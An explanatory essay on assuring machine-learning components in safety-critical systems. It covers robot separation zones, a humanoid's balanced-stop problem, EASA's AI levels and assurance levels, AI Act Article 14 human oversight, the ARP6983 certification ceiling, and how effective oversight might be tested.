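Most designers avoid relying on a learned detector to stop a robot when a worker gets too close. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021) recommends never letting a learned classifier control a machine's movements directly. A simpler component that engineers can analyse should check the classifier's output first, much as in the Simplex architecture. In a factory, a certified scanner and controller usually guarantee the stop, and the learned component is meant to make that stop unnecessary.

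In the example above, suppose a learned detector finds a worker 3 m away and slows the arm from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s. With the same braking, the arm stops in 0.1 seconds, and the separation distance falls from 1.4 m to about 0.66 m. Once a certified speed monitor confirms the lower speed, the scanner can switch to the smaller zone, so the worker can come closer without stopping the robot.

If the detector misses the worker, the arm keeps moving at 1 m/s and the scanner keeps the larger zone. The robot then stops when the worker is 1.4 m away, and the only loss is production time. The arm can speed up again only after the scanner confirms that the larger zone is empty.

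The learned part can also work offline. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner slows the robot as a worker approaches and stops it at an inner boundary. A camera system records where workers spend time and proposes new zones and speeds to save time or floor space. An engineer can check each proposal against the separation formula before using it. The check matters because even a side of the robot that workers visit once a month needs the full distance.

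The drawback is that the learned part is only allowed to make the robot more cautious than the scanner requires. Much of the time Bricher and Müller saved came from letting their robot move faster near a worker than the scanner would have allowed. That gain would be lost unless the learned detector itself met the required failure rate, and their results suggest it is far from doing so.

### When stopping means falling

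This arrangement also works fairly well for wheeled mobile robots, because they can carry a certified scanner and they stay upright when they brake or lose power. The separation distance has to account for the movement of the whole robot as well as its arm.

A humanoid robot needs power and working software to stay on its feet. An ordinary emergency stop cuts the power, which would make a walking humanoid fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this problem the "fail-passive gap". The safe state for a humanoid is a balanced standstill, which the robot has to maintain actively.

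Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 m cell for a Unitree G1, a small humanoid that moved cubes between two workstations. A light curtain guarded the open side, and a certified controller sent the stop command by radio. The robot also had a lidar that stopped it near obstacles, but they left the lidar out of the safety argument because nobody had established how reliable it was.

The light curtain responded in 11 milliseconds, but the robot took 0.3 to 1 second to stop. A humanoid with one foot in the air has to finish its step before it can stop, and stopping too abruptly can make it fall. The researchers put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds. If the radio link took its permitted maximum of 192 milliseconds, the total would be nearly 1.3 seconds, in which a person walks about 2 m. That is already a long distance for such a small cell, and the robot's own movement adds to it.

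The team interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stop every time. But 12 successes don't rule out a fall in as many as one stop in five, and the team has not yet reported stopping distances or results for people crossing the curtain. The certified part of the system can prove that it sent the command, but not that the robot will stay upright.

One proposed remedy is a neural network that predicts when the robot is about to leave the recoverable set, the states from which it can still stop without falling, and triggers a stop before it does. Ding and colleagues expect this to reduce the risk, but a learned prediction does not provide the guaranteed failure rate that certification requires. Physical barriers that keep people beyond the reach of a falling robot are much easier to verify.

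Existing standards do not cover mobile robots that balance actively. BSI, the British standards body, says that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots of this kind, and that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around. ISO is writing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, for self-balancing robots in workplaces closed to the general public. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, and a second part on installing such robots had yet to follow. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, so the first part should appear around mid-2028.

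ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry, and a revised version was in ISO's approval phase in June 2026. Standards for learned detectors are also unfinished. That month NVIDIA, which sells safety computers for robots, described ISO/IEC TS 22440, on AI in safety functions, as still emerging. It also announced that Agility, the maker of the humanoid Digit, was building NVIDIA's technology into a system for detecting people. Until these standards are ready, manufacturers can certify the sensors around a humanoid but have no agreed way to certify that it will stop without falling.

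## Europe's aviation rules for AI: what the human must be able to do

Aviation has no settled way to approve learned components either, but Europe's regulator describes the human's role more fully than the factory standards do. Since December 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published drafts on what pilots, air traffic controllers and remote operators must be able to do with an AI system. In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs training, timely alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from its failures.

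| Document | Published | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning that assists people or works with them | Guidance |
| First proposed rule (NPA 2025-07) | November 2025 | General requirements for the same kinds of system | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds systems that work with little or no human involvement | Comments closed in August 2026 |
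| Second proposed rule | Not by September 2026 | Applies the general requirements to separate areas of aviation | Awaited |

None of these documents is binding law. But EASA already uses the first two concept papers in certification projects through *special conditions*, which are requirements for a particular product whose technology the ordinary rules do not cover.

The proposed rule is moving slowly. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported just before the final conference sessions in September 2026 that EASA had not yet responded to the comments. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) said the second proposal was due in 2026. That proposal has a lot to cover, since the regulations EASA lists for adaptation include those on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic management and aerodromes.

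### From assistance to full authority

EASA sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they do without a person. The subdivisions in the table come from mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 3. The examples for Levels 1 and 2 resemble cases in the 2024 paper, and the drone examples are illustrations.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does | Example |
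|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it | Software that sorts sensor data |
| 1A | Improves what the user perceives | Makes every decision | A prediction of how fast an aircraft will climb, shown to a controller |
| 1B | Helps the user choose | Makes every decision | A suggested radio frequency |
| 2A: cooperation | Acts to help the user reach a goal | Supervises and can override it | Automatic steering along a taxiway |
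| 2B: collaboration | Pursues a shared goal with the user | Remains mainly responsible and can override it | A virtual co-pilot |
| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Steps in from a distance when alerted | A cargo drone with a remote supervisor |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Nothing | A drone that flies and lands unsupervised |

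EASA also gives each system an *assurance level*, which depends on how much damage a failure could do. The higher the assurance level, the more evidence the developer has to supply. This second rating is needed because a system's AI level does not reliably indicate its risk. A Level 1 display that shows the runway in the wrong place could cause a crash, while a small Level 3 drone over an empty field may endanger nobody.

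The levels apply only to AI. Garmin's Autoland can take over an entire flight, as much authority as a Level 3 system has, but it appears to consist of conventional software and so would fall outside this framework. Limiting the framework to AI makes sense for checking the code, but less for the people on board. An automatic takeover can confuse pilots whether or not it uses a neural network, as one briefly did to the King Air pilots in Colorado.

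### What the user needs from the system

EASA's 2024 paper has a chapter on human factors, with sections on explanations, teamwork, the interface, errors and failures. Much of the chapter depends on the declared *operational domain*, the operational design domain of the system as a whole. The system should check that its inputs stay within that domain and alert the user when they do not.

The domain also helps developers justify a learned component's output. An engineer cannot trace that output back to a written requirement, so the developer instead shows that it arose under conditions that the training and test data covered. According to mefby, EASA calls the declared domain a "proxy" for traceability. This is weaker assurance than traceability, since a network can be wrong even under conditions that appear often in its data.

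EASA answers the common objection that nobody can follow a neural network's reasoning by distinguishing two audiences for explanations. Engineers and accident investigators need technical detail about how the model reached its output. The pilot needs only enough information to decide what to do next, delivered when there is time to read it. For example, a pilot can use a message that the camera has lost sight of the runway's edge, but a full list of the network's several million weights would help neither audience.

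Dividing the work is harder when the division can change during a flight. Suppose a virtual co-pilot takes over the radio while the pilot deals with an engine fire. If it is unclear when the radio passes back to the pilot, a call from air traffic control may go unanswered because each leaves the reply to the other. Airline crews avoid this by saying aloud who has control, and a Level 2B system needs an equally clear exchange. The pilot must also be able to override the system at any time, using a control that works even if the AI has frozen.

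EASA treats the user's errors separately from the system's failures. A well-designed system makes user errors, such as selecting the wrong runway, less likely, tolerates them or points them out. If the system fails, it should diagnose the problem, propose a solution and help the pilot carry it out. It cannot do this if the failure is silent, because it cannot diagnose an error it has not detected.

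EASA also expects developers to consider whether users will lose skills and to plan training to prevent it. A pilot who has let software steer on the ground for a year may have to take over on an icy taxiway at night, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983. The airline could schedule regular manual taxiing, but it would give up some of the convenience it paid for. Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA also raised the worry about skill loss, according to Airport Industry-News' *EASA Releases Research Survey on AI Ethics in Aviation*.

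### A worked example: warning a pilot on final approach

In this hypothetical example, the developer of a camera system that guides a pilot to the runway wants to meet EASA's requirement for explanations that suit the moment. The figures are illustrative.

The aircraft flies at 70 m/s down a slope of 3 degrees, so it loses about 3.7 m of height each second. The pilot must decide by 60 m above the runway whether to land or to climb away and try again. If the pilot needs 5 seconds to notice a warning, understand it and decide, the aircraft loses 18 m, so the warning must come at 78 m or higher. A longer message that takes another 5 seconds to read would have to appear at 97 m or higher.

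The developer can use this calculation to spread the information over the flight:

| Moment | Time available | What the pilot or engineer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the approach | Minutes | The conditions the system needs, next to the current weather report |
| Early in the approach | About 30 seconds | A note that the light is close to the lower limit |
| Near the decision height | 5 seconds | A sound and two words: "guidance unreliable" |
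| After the flight | Days | The recorded images and the monitor's readings |

The developer next tests the warning on pilots in a simulator. As with drivers taking over a car, the slowest pilots matter more than the average. If one pilot in 20 needs 9 seconds, the developer has to raise the warning height to 93 m, simplify the message or accept that some pilots will decide too late.

Some simulator runs should include an error with no warning. In good light and clear air, the network may mistake a taxiway for the runway, and a domain monitor would not flag the error because the conditions are within the network's operating range. In the runway-image tests, even three run-time monitors combined missed about half of the errors. So the developer cannot rely on warnings alone, and the pilot also needs an independent check, such as satellite navigation or a clear view of the runway.

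### Article 14 of the AI Act

EASA wrote its proposed rule in response to the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's section on human oversight, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. The table compares EASA's approach with the abilities that overseers must have under the Act.

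| Article 14 | EASA's approach | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Training; a declared domain and checks on inputs | Silent failures inside the domain |
| Remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Training and realistic human roles | Awareness may not change behaviour |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations suited to the user and the moment | Little time in an emergency |
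| Disregard or reverse the output | Override at Levels 1 and 2 | The person has to notice the error first |
| Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | Override, or remote intervention at Level 3A | An aircraft cannot stop in the air |

The legislators mention a "stop" button, which suits a factory robot better than an aeroplane. The nearest equivalent for a learned component in flight is a switch that disconnects it and leaves something else in control, such as a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a proven backup of the kind used in run-time assurance. How well this works depends on what takes over, and a person who has just looked up from other work may be a poor choice.

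Level 3 is harder to reconcile with Article 14. According to mefby, EASA proposes two forms of oversight for this level. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent technical system takes the place of a human monitor.

Remote oversight, like a level 3 car, offers no protection against an error that raises no alert. When an alert does come, the supervisor starts with little situational awareness and may first have to work out which aircraft sent it.

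A computer overseeing the system could react much faster than a person, and its attention would not lapse from boredom. But Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight by "natural persons", which excludes computers. EASA could answer that the Act lets oversight measures vary with a system's autonomy and context, or that a person still oversees the system in a looser sense by setting its limits before the flight and reviewing its records afterwards. The second answer is doubtful on a plain reading of the Act, which requires effective oversight while the system is in use. The case for delegating oversight to a computer is stronger on safety grounds than on legal ones, provided the overseeing system does not share the sensors and software it is supposed to check.

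### When the requirements apply

The EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI shortly before they were due to take effect in August 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as recruitment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, lists aviation equipment among these products.

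The AI Act affects aircraft mainly through aviation law. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 108* shows that the Act amends the EU's main aviation law, with effect from 27 July 2026. When the European Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the high-risk requirements into account, including Article 14. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law and left aviation authorities in charge of approvals. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet Article 14 mainly through EASA's rules, which EASA and the Commission have yet to finish.

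The amendment treats factory machines in a similar way. The Commission must add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, makers of person detectors that use machine learning have more time but less certainty about what they will have to prove.

The EU also narrowed the definition of a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) explains that a system intended solely to assist users does not perform a safety function, and that the provider determines what the system is for. A tool that suggests radio frequencies might therefore fall outside the duty. White & Case reads the exemption as covering only systems whose failure creates no safety risk, so landing guidance should still fall under the duty. EASA's proposed rule includes assistance systems anyway, which is sensible because pilots can come to depend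 on a tool that its maker describes as a convenience.

### A technical standard with a ceiling

EASA's drafts describe what developers should achieve, but engineers also need an agreed method for developing a learned component and collecting the evidence. SAE and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, have been working on one since 2019. They are writing a single text, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324.

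SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) meeting, describes a cautious first edition of the standard. This edition covers only *supervised* learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and the model may not keep learning in service. It also leaves out human factors, so a developer could follow the whole standard and still not know whether a pilot can use the resulting system.

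The first edition also excludes the most safety-critical functions. Developers may use it only up to development assurance level C, with A being the highest level. The table shows why higher levels are so difficult. It lists the usual failure limits for large aeroplanes and how many failure-free hours a developer would need to demonstrate each limit with 95% confidence if flying were the only evidence.

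| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Major: for example, a much heavier workload for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| B | Hazardous: for example, a few serious injuries or deaths | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

A hundred aircraft flying day and night would need about four months to gather the evidence for level C, 34 years for level B and 3,400 years for level A. Retraining the model would restart the count. Conventional software would need just as many flight hours, but its developers avoid this by tracing the code to its requirements and testing each part. Nobody can yet do this for the weights of a neural network, so critics are right for now that the evidence for the highest levels cannot be produced, at least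 when the safety case depends entirely on the learned component.

Developers can get around the ceiling if a conventional monitor and backup can prevent the catastrophe. Those two parts can then carry the high assurance level and the learned component a lower one. EASA is also considering a second option. According to mefby, a system that makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. EASA would not allow this for the most catastrophic failures.

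This *net safety benefit* is easiest to justify when the alternative is very bad. A learned system that lands an aircraft after its only pilot has collapsed could fail one time in a hundred and still save most of the people who would otherwise have died. The argument is much weaker for a system that replaces a healthy pilot, because its developer has to compare the system's rare failures with both the mistakes human crews make and the accidents they prevent, and nobody reliably records the accidents they prevent.

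The standard is late. The first ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the text as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026, the same date as for a separate report on human factors. Work on reinforcement learning should follow in mid-2027. EASA already discusses that technique in Proposed Issue 3, so for a while its guidance will cover reinforcement learning without the standard meant to support it.

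### How the FAA differs

The FAA has not adopted EASA's levels. In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, it planned to work within existing rules and industry standards, starting with low-risk uses and expanding as experience grows. It also separates AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in flight, because approving a system's behaviour means little if that behaviour can change afterwards.

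EASA describes the relationship between people and AI as "human-AI teaming", while the FAA warns against treating AI as a person and regards it as a tool, for which designers and operators are responsible. Their positions are closer in practice, because EASA also leaves the human mainly responsible at Level 2B. The FAA's wording is less likely to make a pilot expect a colleague's judgement from a program, but EASA's is more useful to a designer deciding whether the human or the AI should speak or act, and how each keeps track of the other.

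A manufacturer that wants to sell in both markets will need evidence that satisfies both agencies. A shared technical standard would help, which is one reason the delay to ARP6983 matters outside Europe.

### Two methods from outside aviation

The Safety-Critical Systems Club and the University of York have written guidance for autonomous machines of any kind. Two of the Club's objectives for developers are that the system must make only "reasonable" demands on people and must behave safely when it has a fault. In York's method, SACE, the developer describes where the machine will operate, looks for dangerous situations, designs a safe way to handle them and builds the safety case along the way. One step requires a strategy for when the machine operates outside its intended domain.

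A Level 3A drone service shows how they differ. Suppose one person supervises ten cargo drones, each drone raises an alert once an hour on average, and each alert takes two minutes to resolve. The supervisor is busy for only about 20 minutes an hour, but if the alerts are independent, there is a 26% chance that another drone will raise an alert before the supervisor has resolved the first. In a thunderstorm the alerts are not independent, and most of the fleet may request help within a few minutes, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

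The Club's objective requires the developer to ask whether one person can do this job, but it sets no numerical limit, so an optimistic developer can answer yes. Uber presumably thought its demands on a lone safety driver were reasonable too. SACE instead leads the developer to ask what a drone should do in the storm while nobody answers. It might circle, return or land at a site checked in advance. If the developer has a good answer, the supervisor's workload matters much less.

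The two methods work best together, because a strategy whose last step is to ask the supervisor fails if 10 drones reach that step at once. EASA suggests that regulators ask whether the human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, which is close to the Club's objective. Its framework is more specific than either method about how much evidence a developer must provide, because it ties the amount to the assurance level.

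### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

Legal scholars doubt that regulators can enforce Article 14 as it stands. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says no clear standard defines when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on the system's provider and paying too little attention to design and working conditions as causes of over-reliance.

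The Tempe crash supports this second criticism. Making Uber's safety driver more aware of automation bias would probably have done less to prevent it than putting a second person back in the car.

Aviation can partly solve the testing problem because pilots already train in simulators, where an examiner can feed wrong outputs into the system and count how many pilots overrule them. But the samples will be small, and even if all 20 pilots in a test catch the error, the proportion of all pilots who would miss it could still be as high as one in seven. Pilots will also be more alert than usual, since they expect something to go wrong in a simulator.

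Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* also reports industry concern that the cost of compliance could slow development. EASA replies that the work should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the output. If someone fully and independently verifies everything a tool produces, the tool may need no approval. This saves money when people actually do the checking. But an engineer who has found no mistakes in a thousand reports may start to skim them, and safety will then depend on an unapproved tool. EASA would need to look at how people check the output after a year of use, as well as at the written procedure.

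Aviation professionals surveyed by EASA also worried about privacy, accountability and safety, and a majority wanted strong regulation and supervision, according to Airport Industry-News. Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, took the result as support for a balanced set of rules. Pilots' unions have already objected to removing one of two pilots during the cruise, and their argument about losing a qualified person applies even more strongly to Level 3. EASA responded on reduced crews by asking for proof on two-pilot flights first, and it could ask the same of a learned system meant to fly alone one day.

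In July, money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* (2026) reported that EASA was also preparing a large public survey, which would cover whether AI may make decisions and whether operators must be able to intervene at any moment. Operators cannot do this at Level 3B, so if most people insist on it, EASA may find Level 3B easier to approve for freight over open country than for passengers.
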